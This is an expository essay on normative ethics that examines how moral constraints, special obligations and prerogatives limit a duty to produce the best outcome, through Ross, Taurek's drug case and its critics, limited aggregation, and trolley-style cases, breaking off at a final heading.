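# Moral constraints, special obligations and the reason to choose the best permissible option

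## How constraints, special obligations and prerogatives limit the duty to do the most good

Act consequentialism is the view that one must always do whatever available act has the best outcome, judged impartially. Few people live by it, and most who hear it think it is false. They believe that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save several others, that parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers, and that nobody has to give up everything to do good. But they usually also think that outcomes matter a great deal within these limits. Someone who can pull either two people or ten out of a river, without harming anyone or breaking a promise either way, seems to have strong reason to save the ten.

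Philosophers have long argued over whether these beliefs are consistent, often using small invented cases such as a surgeon with five dying patients, a promise to a friend, or a rescue from a collapsing building. The cases are artificial so that the results of each option can be fixed in advance, which makes it easier to see which other facts about a choice matter morally.

### Act consequentialism and the adding up of benefits

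In the survey chapter *Consequentialism*, Portmore defines the view as the claim that an act is permissible if and only if, and ultimately because, no alternative open to the agent has an impersonally better outcome. When two acts tie for best, either is permissible. The words "ultimately because" exclude people who agree about which acts are permissible but for a different reason, such as someone who thinks God forbids every act except the best one.

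This leaves open what makes an outcome good. Aggregate consequentialism ranks outcomes by the total benefits to everyone minus the total harms. In a case from Portmore, a drug made from all of your blood would give each of eight billion and one people one extra unit of well-being, a unit being the mildest of pleasures for the briefest of moments. Making the drug kills you, and your death deprives you of exactly eight billion units. The total rises by one, so on this view you must die. A consequentialist could avoid this conclusion by denying that tiny benefits add up in this way, or by counting a fair distribution of benefits as part of what makes an outcome good. They would still be an act consequentialist, but not an aggregate one.

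Rule consequentialism judges whole codes of rules by their results, and holds that an act is wrong if the best code would forbid it. McNaughton and Rawling point out in *Deontology* that the best code would contain a fairly simple rule against killing the innocent, and rules about looking after friends and family, so a rule consequentialist can accept much of ordinary morality. The conflict in this section is with the view that judges each act by its own results.

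### Three departures from doing the most good

An act consequentialist thinks that everyone has the same moral aim, namely that things go as well as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in 1984. A moral theory is agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. The aim that fewer people be killed is agent-neutral, while the aim that I not kill is agent-relative because it refers to the person who has it.

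The common aim is that as much good as possible be done overall, not that each person do as much good as they can. In McNaughton and Rawling's example, your neighbour will produce no good if you produce ten units, but will produce six units if you produce only five. You should then produce five, because the total will be eleven rather than ten.

A **constraint** is a moral rule against a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when the act would have better results. In the usual example, called Transplant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others.

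Thomas Nagel gives an example involving a much smaller harm in *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures published in 1980 in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. You crash your car on a lonely road one winter night, and the friends riding with you are badly hurt. You run to the only house nearby, where an old woman is looking after her small grandchild. She has a car, but she gets frightened and locks herself in the bathroom, and you cannot find the keys. You realize that she might tell you where they are if you twisted the child's arm outside the door. Twisting the child's arm is obviously a lesser evil than your friends never reaching a hospital. If only that comparison mattered, you should twist the arm. Nagel infers from the difficulty of the choice that there must be some special reason against doing such a thing.

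The reason not to twist a child's arm is agent-relative. It counts much more against twisting an arm yourself than in favour of stopping somebody else from doing so, which is puzzling if the point is to protect children's arms. Philosophers disagree about how strict constraints are. Kant held that one may not lie even to prevent a murder. Others think that one may break a constraint when the good at stake exceeds some threshold.

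**Special obligations** are duties owed only to particular people, such as one's children or someone to whom one made a promise. If you have promised to help Jane and cannot help both her and John, you should help Jane, even if John would benefit more. Special obligations are also agent-relative, in that each of us must look after our own family. McNaughton and Rawling contrast this with a consequentialism that counts parental care as a good. On that view, you should neglect your own children whenever doing so would increase the total amount of parental care.

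Promises are the clearest example of special obligations, because the person who makes one intends to take on a duty. Family ties are harder to account for. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Nagel was less confident that reasons of this kind resist an agent-neutral explanation, and it is unclear whether they require us to put our children first or merely permit it.

A prerogative is a permission to do less than the best because of the sacrifice the best would require of the agent. Unlike constraints, which forbid some ways of promoting the general good, prerogatives limit what we must do for it. In a passage that Dorsey (2013) quotes, John Rawls described acts of heroism as acts that would normally be duties if not for the loss or risk to the person who does them. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, or beyond the call of duty. Prerogatives are much easier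 to believe in than to justify, and Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, complained that most moral philosophers bring them in "without even a word" of defence.

A requiring reason tends to make an act obligatory, as when a stranger will die unless you help. A permitting reason can keep an act from being wrong without tending to make it obligatory. If you would lose a hand in the rescue, that may make it permissible not to help, but you would do nothing wrong by helping anyway. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* (2021), call permitting reasons "justifying reasons" and explain supererogation as a clash between requiring and justifying reasons.

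### Ross's several duties

W. D. Ross developed a theory that accommodates most of these limits. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued mainly against G. E. Moore, who held that an act is right because it produces more good than any other act open to the agent. Ross thought Moore had oversimplified our relations with other people. On Moore's view, your neighbour matters morally only as someone you might benefit, but he may also be your creditor, your friend or someone to whom you made a promise.

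Ross held that each of these relations is the basis of a *prima facie* duty. He used the term for a feature of an act, such as its being the keeping of a promise, that would make the act one's duty if nothing else of moral significance were involved. He admitted that the name is unfortunate, since it suggests something that merely looks like a duty at first sight. Usually other morally significant features are involved, and one has to weigh them all against each other. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of *prima facie* rightness over *prima facie* wrongness.

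Ross's first list of duties has seven entries, but he treated two of them, justice and self-improvement, as part of the duty to produce good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) therefore counts five basic duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs one has done, to return services, to produce as much good as possible, and not to harm others. None is a special case of another, and they differ in weight. Ross thought the duty not to harm was more binding than the duty to help, and wrote that in general one may not kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give alms to another.

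Ross argued that the duty to keep promises does not reduce to a duty to produce good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing. Everything else about the two acts is equally good. If Moore is right, you must break the promise. Ross thought that hardly anyone believes this on reflection, and that only a much greater difference in value would justify breaking it. He thought you should keep the promise even if the other act would produce the 1,001 units for A himself.

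Moore's side can reply that the two acts are never equal in their other effects. Every kept promise strengthens people's trust in promises, and every broken one weakens it. So keeping the promise is worth 1,000 + *x*, breaking it is worth 1,001 − *y*, and the effects on trust are large enough to make keeping it better. Ross answered by increasing the immediate good from breaking the promise to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is some small amount. Subtracting *y* for the damage to trust leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than keeping the promise is worth. A utilitarian who has already counted every effect on trust must now say that you should break your word for the sake of *z*. Ross found that no easier to believe than the original verdict. He also described two men dying together, alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nothing either of them does can affect anyone's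 trust in promises, but the promise still seems to bind.

The appeal to trust therefore fails, at least as a complete explanation. Other replies do better. In 1932, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge collected promises that seem not to bind at all. In one, a rich miser poses as a pauper and extracts a promise of $100. A utilitarian can say that honouring frauds does no good, whereas Ross had to argue that the miser had broken an implied agreement to tell the truth. Other followers of Moore count a broken promise as bad in itself. This handles the case of 1,000 against 1,001 units of good without appealing to trust, but it does not make the duty agent-relative. If broken promises are bad no matter who breaks them, you should break yours whenever that would prevent two equally bad breaches by other people, and most of us don't understand promising that way.

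How much the argument proves also depends on what one counts as evidence. Ross treated the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of a science. A utilitarian willing to revise those convictions can accept the verdict about the extra unit.

Ross wrote that where no special obligation applies, "we ought to do what will produce most good". Even where one does apply, he thought the amount of good at stake helps to decide what is right. This duty is demanding because the agent's own losses count as losses of good but carry no extra weight for being the agent's own. Ross's theory therefore has no prerogative, although it includes constraints and special obligations.

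### What "permissible" has to mean

"One should choose the best permissible option" is an ambiguous summary of the ordinary view, and on its most natural reading it cannot state a requirement. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a rule of this form, which excludes acts that violate a constraint and selects from the rest the one that does most for some goal. Nozick immediately added that he did not mean to imply that morality contains goals one must pursue, which was a sensible caution given the ambiguity.

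"Permissible" normally means not wrong, all things considered, so you may do something exactly when you are not required to refrain from it. Suppose two acts are both permissible and one has a better outcome. If you were required to do the better one, the other would be wrong, and therefore not permissible after all. So in this sense of the word, nobody can be required to take the best of several permissible options. If only one option is permissible, you must take it, but nothing follows from this about the value of outcomes.

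One repair is to use "permissible" in a weaker sense, for acts that no constraint or special obligation rules out. Such an act can still be wrong because the agent could have done something better. The other repair keeps the normal sense of "permissible" but drops the requirement to choose the best permissible option, claiming only that one has most reason to choose it.

Prerogatives are what make this more than a quibble. They rule nothing out, so they have no part in the initial sorting of options. They matter afterwards, when the question is whether one has to take the best of what remains. (Thresholds, by contrast, come in at the start. If the stakes are high enough to override a constraint, the act stays on the list.)

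People who accept the sorting can hold views of quite different strength about what follows it:

- *The strict view.* One must take the best remaining option. This is Ross's position when no other duty stands in the way. It has a recent ally in Fritts and Miller, in *Must We Be Perfect?* (2021), who argue that the best possible act is always obligatory and that nothing goes beyond the call of duty. They do so without assuming consequentialism or any other particular moral theory.
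- *The conditional view.* One may do nothing if helping would cost a great deal, but if one does help, one must do the better thing when it costs no more. Muñoz and Pummer think this plausible of a rescuer who would lose both legs whether he saved one stranger or two.
- *The reasons view.* One has strong reason to take the best remaining option, and does no wrong by taking another.

### Four options

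Suppose that what happens to nine strangers depends on you. Five are in hospital, dying of organ failure. The sixth is a healthy man whose organs would save them. The other three are in a burning house across town. You have made no promises to any of them, and you have time for only one of these things:

- kill the healthy man, so that the five get his organs
- go to the house and bring out all three people, losing a hand in the fire
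- go to the house and bring out one of them, losing the hand just the same
- stay at home

| Option | Deaths among the nine | Act consequentialism | Strict view | Conditional view | Reasons view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save five | 4 | must | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Rescue three | 5 | wrong | must | may | may, with most reason |
| Rescue one | 7 | wrong | wrong | wrong | may |
| Stay at home | 8 | wrong | wrong | may | may |

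Act consequentialism favours the killing, because four deaths are fewer than five and killing does not require you to lose a hand. The other columns are based on a constraint against killing whose threshold is higher than this. Ross had no formula for setting such a threshold. He thought no general rule could fix how much one duty weighs against another, and quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

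Without the killing, Ross has to say that you must walk into the fire. He agrees with the act consequentialist that staying at home is wrong even though you would lose a hand, since three lives are worth far more than a hand. On the conditional view, you may stay at home because you would lose your hand. If the rescue would only singe your coat, you would have to bring out all three people. On the reasons view, you may also stay at home, but you may instead go in, lose the hand, and save only one person, leaving two to burn whom you could have brought out without further loss.

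Special obligations can change which options are permissible to begin with. If three people were in danger and you could save either your daughter or the other two, your duty to her might rule out saving the two, even though that would save more people.

The conditional view is probably the closest of these positions to what most people think. It is hard to tell someone who refused to sacrifice a hand that they did wrong, and about as hard to defend a rescuer who leaves two people in the fire for no reason. But according to the bottom two rows of the view's column, staying at home is permissible and rescuing one person is wrong, even though one more person dies if you stay at home.

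## Saving David or five strangers with one drug

To test whether you have to choose the better outcome, it helps to start with a case where no other considerations apply. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took such a case from Philippa Foot. You own a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Whichever way you give the drug away, you harm nobody, break no promise and lose nothing yourself.

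Most people think it's obvious that you should save the five. Act consequentialists agree, and so would Ross, because the duty to produce good is the only one of his duties that applies here. Taurek thought you had no duty to save the five. If he was right, you have no strong reason to do what turns out best, even in a case as plain as this one.

### From a friend to a coin toss

Taurek supposed that the person who needs the whole supply is David, whom you know and like, and that the other five are strangers. He thought you may give David the drug. He expected many readers to agree, including some who believe that you must save five strangers rather than one, but he argued that these two views are inconsistent. David's death is not a worse event because you like him. You also don't owe him the drug, as you might if he had a contract for it. If you did, you would have to save him, and hardly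 anyone thinks that about a person they merely like. Your only reason to favor him is your preference, which is usually far too weak to cancel a serious duty. If the five had a contract for the drug, or if they were soldiers and you were their army doctor, you would have to treat them however much you liked David. Taurek concluded that if you may save David, you never had a duty to save the five.

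You could avoid this conclusion by saying that it is wrong to save David. Taurek replied by imagining that David owns the drug. You try to persuade him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one. David asks, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, just as each stranger's death would be worse for that stranger. Taurek thought that none of the five had a claim on David's drug, so David would wrong nobody by taking it. And if David may put his own survival first, someone else who owns the drug may also put David's survival first.

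Taurek based this on the view that a death matters because of what the person who dies loses, just as the loss of an arm matters because the person would miss it. When five people die, none of them loses more than David would, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great. Similarly, he wrote, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. He valued objects differently. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they would be worth five times as much to him.

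When all six are strangers, Taurek saw no reason to favour either side, and said he would toss a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same with one person on one side and fifty on the other. On average, tossing a coin saves three people in the first case and 25.5 in the second, though you could have saved five or fifty for certain.

Taurek wrote only that he would toss a coin, though philosophers often attribute to him a duty to do so. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that his position is weaker than a requirement to equalize everyone's chances. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads him as allowing you to save the one, save the five or toss a coin. On this reading, you must still save someone if doing so requires little sacrifice from you, and you may not leave out anyone in the group you are saving if you could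 include them with no extra burden on anyone.

Taurek also considered a case in which a volcano erupts on an island and the captain of the only rescue ship is halfway between a crowd at the north end and a handful of people at the south end. He conceded that the captain may have a duty to go north, but thought the duty could come from an agreement among the people who share the ship. Before they know where they will be in an emergency, a rule of saving the larger number gives each of them the best chance of being rescued, so they could all accept it. This justification fails if some of them know they will always live in the sparsely populated south.

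### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, first objected to the inference from what David may do to what you may do. Suppose you can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without sacrificing anything yourself. Surely you should save the life. Many people also think that the second stranger, if the choice were his, could save his arm instead. Parfit explained the difference by calling the permission agent-relative, meaning that each of us may give some priority to our own welfare. It covers the second stranger, who would be saving his own arm, but not you.

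Taurek considered this case and accepted the consequence that it would not be wrong for him to save one person's arm and let the other person die. Few people will agree with him, and without a further argument they do not need to. If David's permission to take the drug is also agent-relative, it does not permit you to choose him over the five.

Parfit dealt separately with the argument from friendship. He agreed that merely preferring to save David is too weak a reason to cancel a duty to save five people, but it is more plausible to conclude that you must save the five than that you never had a duty. If you love David, his death would be a terrible loss to you, and that might well make a difference. Neither case shows that you may save one stranger rather than five.

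Parfit then defended adding up different people's suffering. You might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches over your life are worse than one migraine because you would suffer more in total. If fifty people have one such headache each, the total is about the same. Taurek's objection that nobody feels this total also applies to your own fifty headaches, since you never feel them all at once. Parfit found the same mistake in C. S. Lewis, who wrote that adding a million fellow-sufferers adds no more pain.

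Taurek thought that if five deaths were worse than one, there would be something morally wrong with David for preferring to survive. Parfit replied that people can prefer the worse of two outcomes without any moral failing when the better one would demand too great a sacrifice from them. He granted that tossing a coin has something in its favour, because it gives David a chance, but he thought the additional deaths outweighed this. It is bad luck for David that he needs the whole supply, but tossing a coin would not get rid of bad luck, because it makes more depend on luck.

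Taurek's answer to Parfit appeared posthumously in 2021. He held that pain and suffering are magnitudes that cannot be summed across individuals, and suspected that talk of such sums involves a metaphysical fiction. According to Muñoz, he had similar doubts about collective beauty, skill and talent. This is hard to accept as a claim about what exists. Three headaches have occurred whether I have one on each of three days or three people have one each today. Taurek's view is more plausible if he accepts that such totals exist but denies that they give anyone a reason to act. Parfit's comparison with the headaches in one life does not refute that denial, because a single person bears all of those headaches and can decide that avoiding them is worth a migraine.

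### Letting the next person break the tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without relying on any such total, that you must save the larger group. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out their reasoning with three people. Alan needs all of some medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were in danger, their claims would balance and you could save either. If Christine is in danger too and you may still save Alan, you seem to be deciding exactly as you would have without her. Scanlon thought she could object to this, because her life should have the same moral significance as anyone else's, and that her claim therefore has to break the tie.

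Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view. Once she is there, you may save her, and if you save Bob you must save her too. The same is true of everyone else in the case. Doggett then adds a fourth person, Diane, whom you can save along with Bob and Christine. According to Kamm and Scanlon, you already had to save Bob and Christine, so adding Diane changes whom you have to save but not which group you should choose. If that is enough to show that Diane's life counts, it should be enough for Christine. Kamm and Scanlon can insist that Christine's presence must determine which group you should save, but Taurek denied this.

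Michael Otsuka raised a different problem in 2000. The argument was supposed to compare people's claims one at a time. But Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's, so by itself it could only tie with his. It prevails because Bob's claim balances Alan's. Together, Bob's and Christine's claims outweigh one that neither could outweigh alone, which looks very much like adding them up.

Christine could also make a difference through a lottery in which each of the three has one ticket and you save the winner's whole group. Alan then has a one in three chance of being saved, and Bob and Christine each have a two in three chance. Scanlon thought that once you have given everyone's claim its due, you have no reason left to hold a lottery. That is convincing if a second claim on one side decides whom you should save, but someone who doubts this has no reason to give up the lottery. The tie-breaking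 argument describes quite well how a person who already counts numbers might weigh claims, but it gives Taurek little reason to start counting them.

### A Kantian who would still save the larger group

In *Can't Kant Count?*, Tenenbaum (2023) agrees with Taurek that two lives are not worth more than one in the way two coats are worth more than one. Kant held that things have a price and people have dignity. You can trade up from something with a price, for example by swapping the shoes you are wearing for an identical pair plus some money. Tenenbaum thinks you cannot trade up from one person to two, so the supposedly greater value of saving two does not defeat the reason to save one.

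In Tenenbaum's example, Sam is wading into a pond to save Chris, a drowning baby who has just smiled at her. A lifeguard phones to say that two babies are drowning in another pond nearby, and that she should leave Chris and save them. Tenenbaum thinks Sam is permitted to refuse, although she should have gone to the other pond if she had known about both from the start.

Tenenbaum argues that the first of these judgments does not rest on the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. We would be just as tempted by the fallacy, he says, if Sam were halfway to the pond and had not yet seen who was in it, but he thinks she should turn around in that case.

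He believes that one can explain the duty to save the larger group at the outset without saying that two lives have more value. Before Sam starts, she has to choose between the two rescues, and she may need a principle that she could justify to everyone involved. This fits well with Taurek's ship, whose owners could agree on a rule before they knew where they would be. It is less clear how it helps with the drug, since David already knows that he would die under the rule. Sam's case does raise a problem for anyone who thinks that only the number of lives matters in a rescue of strangers, because then a smile and a few steps into the water could not make up for the death of an additional child.

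### Whether equality settles the matter

Parfit ended his reply with a short argument for saving the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek had also appealed to equality, saying that a policy of always saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person's survival. Muñoz uses voting rules to argue that neither of them can win the dispute by appealing to equality.

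Under majority rule, the result doesn't depend on who casts which vote. This is a good sense in which the rule treats voters equally, and counting lives resembles it. But unanimity rule also treats voters equally in this sense, since everyone has an equally strong veto. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, because no group, however large, can outvote a single person with as much to lose.

The tie-breaking argument also requires that one additional vote always breaks a tie. This is true under majority rule but not under a rule that requires two thirds of the votes, which still seems to treat all voters equally. So Kamm and Scanlon are relying on a further idea about how each person should count.

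Muñoz also discusses an argument of Kamm's that makes no mention of votes:

1. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody.
2. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Alan alone.
3. Therefore saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan.

Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the second step. Taurek can say that the two rescues are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are good in different ways, so one cannot simply replace the other. Many people think of careers this way. You might find that neither law nor music would be a better career for you, and that a small pay rise in law does not settle the choice, although it would if the two careers were exactly equal.

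Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but he conjectures that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether the numbers count.

### Giving each person a better chance

In *Save the Five*, Barnett (2024) claims there is such an argument. It starts from the premise that if you can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else, you should.

Six people are numbered 1 to 6. Yesterday, a die roll determined which of them went to a small island alone while the other five went to a larger one. You do not know the result, and you must now decide where to send a rescue ship. As far as you know, each person has a 5/6 chance of survival if you send it to the larger island and a 1/6 chance if you send it to the small one.

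Barnett then imagines splitting the decision into a separate choice for each person. You could arrange for person 1 to survive only if the die showed 1, or only if it showed something else, and do the same for the others with their own numbers. With two choices for each of six people, there are sixty-four possible plans. In every plan but one, somebody has a 1/6 chance when you could have given them a 5/6 chance without affecting anyone else. The exception is the plan that gives everybody a 5/6 chance, which saves exactly five people and has the same result as sending the ship to the larger island.

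A few of the other plans could save all six. One gives person 1 the worse chance and everyone else the better one. If the die showed 1, everybody lives. If it showed anything else, person 1 and the person whose number came up both die. Barnett objects that this plan greatly reduces one person's chance of survival just so that everyone might share the same fate.

A follower of Taurek can accept all this and say that the drug case is different, because there you know who will die if you save the five. Barnett asks what you would have to know for this to matter. Deciding to call the person on the small island "Sam" would teach you nothing. Learning that this person comes second in alphabetical order would hardly release you from a duty to save five lives. Names and photographs do not seem much better. Perhaps detailed knowledge of someone's life would make a difference, but then Taurek's view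 would no longer apply to strangers, the people it was meant to cover.

This is the best of the replies to Taurek. Its premise is hard to deny, and Taurek had more or less accepted the conclusion for people who do not yet know where they will be. The weakest point is Barnett's assumption that only the rescuer's knowledge matters. The person on the small island may know where he is and that a ship sent to the other island gives him no chance. Taurek wanted to be able to justify his choice to that person, who could fairly say that your ignorance is no comfort to him. But if his knowledge mattered in this way, your duty to save the five would disappear as soon as the six people learned where they were, even if you learned nothing, which would be strange.

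### One hundred or one hundred and one

Some philosophers who reject Taurek's conclusion accept something like it when the groups are nearly the same size, though five against one is a large difference. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, grants that a coin toss has some moral value and may be right when the difference is small enough. In chapter 2 of *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer defends a similarly qualified conclusion, that you have a duty to save the larger group when you could save at least twice as many people. The five easily meet that condition.

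Pummer thinks there is more requiring reason to save 101 people than to save a different 100, but he finds it plausible that you are permitted to save the 100. Each of the 100 also gives you a permitting reason, and together these reasons may be enough to make saving them permissible.

Barnett's argument seems to apply even when the groups are nearly equal in size. If chance divided 201 people into groups of 100 and 101, saving the larger group would give each person a 101/201 chance of being saved instead of 100/201. The improvement is less than half a percentage point, but it makes nobody's chance worse. Anyone who agrees with Pummer about this case has to restrict Barnett's premise to larger improvements, or explain why it stops applying once you know who is in which group.

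### Lives against headaches

So far everyone in danger has faced the same harm. Taurek thought his view naturally extended what most people believe about unequal harms, since they would not let one person suffer terribly to spare many others a minor pain. But someone can believe this and still count lives. Parfit suggested that we might help the person facing the much greater harm because that person would otherwise be worst off, or because the most urgent claim does not always belong to the side with the worse outcome.

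Many philosophers now accept some form of limited aggregation, the view that many smaller claims can sometimes, but not always, outweigh a larger one. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) gives two examples. You should save a young woman's life rather than prevent any number of people from having liver spots, but you should save the legs of a large enough number of people rather than one man's life. An aggregate consequentialist cannot agree about the liver spots, because enough tiny harms add up to more than a death.

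The usual criterion is that a claim counts against a stronger one only if the two are close enough in strength. Joe Horton argued in 2018 that this leads to a fatal dilemma, which Hart (2024) restates with his own examples in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. In one example, the four harms are, from worst to least bad, death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two harms of one kind balance one harm of the next kind up, and a harm counts only against harms up to two steps above it. Four lost limbs therefore balance one death and five outweigh it, but no number of lost fingers counts against a death.

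Ward A of a hospital has one dying patient, and ward B has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. You can help only one ward, and you choose A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in B. You now have even more reason to help A. But on some versions of limited aggregation, you must switch to B. The five limbs outweigh the death, and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia, since four hundred fingers would have been enough to balance them. This result is the first horn of the dilemma, and Hart agrees that no acceptable view can have it.

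To avoid it, you have to go on helping A. Hart shows what happens if the same patients start out in four separate wards:

| The choice | Whom to help |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | The 5 |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 lost fingers | The 1,000 |
| 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia, or 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | The first group |

The two groups that lost separately win when you put them together, although nobody's injuries have changed. This is the second horn.

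Hart replies that every version of limited aggregation has this second result, so there is no dilemma. If you compare the death with the fingers and the paraplegia with the limbs, the death and the paraplegia take priority. The first two rows of the table pair the same patients differently and give the opposite answer. No verdict about the combined wards can agree with both pairings, but Hart thinks this is not a serious problem. In football, each player on one team may be better than their counterpart on the other, and the other team may still win because its players work well together.

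Patients in a hospital ward do not play together, so the comparison is not enough on its own. But limited aggregation also gives a reason to expect that combining the wards can change the answer. When the wards are separate, the lost fingers are weighed only against paraplegia, and they count. When the wards are combined, the fingers are also weighed against a death, and on this view they count for nothing against it.

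Liao and Lim prefer to change the view by replacing the comparison between claims with a single fixed line. Serious harms, which take away something a person needs to live a good human life, are above the line and all count against one another. Liver spots, hangovers and ice cream headaches are below it and never count against anything above it.

This also solves a problem that Alastair Norcross raised. Suppose you can save one person from death, a thousand from severe impairment, or a million from mild impairment. On some versions of limited aggregation, you should save the thousand, because mild impairment does not count against a death. But on these views, if a boulder then blocks the way to the one person, whom you were not going to save anyway, you should help the million instead. With a fixed line, the boulder makes no difference.

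But Liao and Lim put both the loss of a finger and a very bad case of flu above the line, so enough lost fingers can outweigh a life. At Hart's exchange rates, it would take only nine. They could raise the line to exclude fingers, but wherever they put it, some harm just below it will not count at all against a harm that is barely worse.

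## Killing one person to prevent five killings

In the rescues so far, you could save people without hurting anyone. Most people who think you must give the drug to the five also think that there are things you may not do to save five people, such as killing an innocent person. Philosophers usually discuss this with three cases that Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous in 1985:

- *Transplant.* A surgeon can save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and using his organs.
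- *Footbridge.* A runaway trolley is about to hit five people on the track. You can stop it only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into its path.
- *Switch.* You can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five.

In each case, one person dies if you act and five die if you don't. Most people think it would be wrong to kill the patient or push the man. Many of them think you may turn the trolley, although Thomson herself later doubted that you may.

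### Doing harm and using people

The usual explanation of Transplant is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If the surgeon does nothing, five patients die of organ failure, but he has not killed them. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, illustrates the importance of this distinction by changing Nagel's story about the old woman and her grandchild. Suppose you are driving an injured stranger to hospital and pass the house just as the old woman is about to twist the child's arm. You could stop her, but this would delay help for the stranger, whose pain is much worse than the child's will be. Steuwer thinks you don't have to stop. But in Nagel's story it seems wrong to twist the arm yourself. In both versions the injured get help sooner only if someone twists the child's arm, but in Nagel's story you would be the one who twists it.

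The distinction between doing and allowing does not explain why you may turn the trolley but not push the man, because you kill someone either way. The usual explanation is that pushing the man would be using him. Your plan depends on his body stopping the trolley, just as the surgeon's plan depends on the healthy patient's organs. Turning the trolley would work just as well if the person on the side track weren't there, so his death is only a foreseen side effect.

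Constraints are strictest against harming someone as a means to an end. They don't usually forbid self-defence, because an attacker who is responsible for the threat has no legitimate complaint if you stop him.

### Five murders or one

Someone who cares only about outcomes could still accept these verdicts about Transplant and Footbridge by holding that one murder is worse than five deaths from disease or accident. To rule this out, critics of constraints change the cases so that the one death and the five deaths would all result from the same kind of act.

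*The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) includes a case in which your colleague will kill two patients for their organs unless you kill one. A natural objection is that your colleague could simply decide not to. Bruns avoids this problem with another version of Footbridge, in which a villain has tied five people to the track, started the trolley and fled, so it is too late for him to change his mind. He will have murdered all five unless you push the man off the footbridge, in which case the only murder will be the one you commit.

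People who think it is wrong to push the man in the original case usually think it is wrong here too. They accept what Scheffler, in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, calls an agent-centred restriction. It is at least sometimes wrong to violate such a restriction, even when doing so would minimize the total number of violations of that same restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. The last condition sets aside effects such as a general loss of trust in surgeons.

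Scheffler finds such restrictions puzzling and asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" It is normally rational to choose the option that is certain to achieve your goal better. He calls this maximizing rationality, and points out that we rely on it all the time, whether or not we are consequentialists. Anyone who objects to murder seems to want fewer murders, and pushing the man would better achieve that goal.

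Nozick had already raised this problem for his own view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do whatever your goals are. He distinguished this from aiming to minimize everyone's violations of rights, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone with this aim would not kill the healthy patient to prevent five deaths from disease if doing so would violate the patient's right not to be killed, but they would push the man to prevent five murders.

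According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Nozick thought side constraints would be irrational if rights were based on goals, such as having fewer innocent people die, but he denied that rights are based on goals. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but he still has to explain what rights are based on, and why that basis gives you no reason to reduce the number of violations.

Scheffler considers the reply that each person has only the agent-relative goal of not committing murder. An egoist can say something similar without paradox, because someone who cares only about their own advantage would naturally pursue it even when this leaves more people worse off. But people who believe in constraints also think you should not commit a murder that you would profit from. Scheffler argues that to explain this, they need a moral point of view that includes more than the agent's own interests,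 from which it is better that nobody commits murder. From the same point of view, five murders seem worse than one.

Perhaps the goal is that there be no murders at all, rather than as few as possible. Bruns compares this to the children's game Operation, in which you lose as soon as you touch the metal edge, and touching it fewer times does not help. On this view, pushing the man in Footbridge does not serve the goal, because someone will be murdered whatever you do. But it would be strange to care about murder in this way, as if nothing more were lost after the first victim. Bruns does not rely on the comparison, and restates the puzzle in terms of reasons instead of goals. You have a reason not to murder the man, and you also seem to have reasons to prevent the murders of five others. The puzzle is why those reasons together don't outweigh the reason not to murder him.

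Bruns thinks this puzzle has two parts:

- *The puzzle about rationality.* Whatever makes murder wrong seems to be present five times if the villain succeeds and only once if you push the man. How can it be a reason not to push him?
- *The puzzle about value.* Suppose you can name something that matters and that pushing the man would not promote, such as your own innocence. How can it be morally appropriate to care more about that than about the five people on the track?

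He argues that earlier attempts to defend constraints dealt only with the puzzle about rationality. This is a useful test of those attempts, because it is fairly easy to think of something that pushing the man would not promote, but much harder to show that it matters more than four additional lives.

### Answering for what you do yourself

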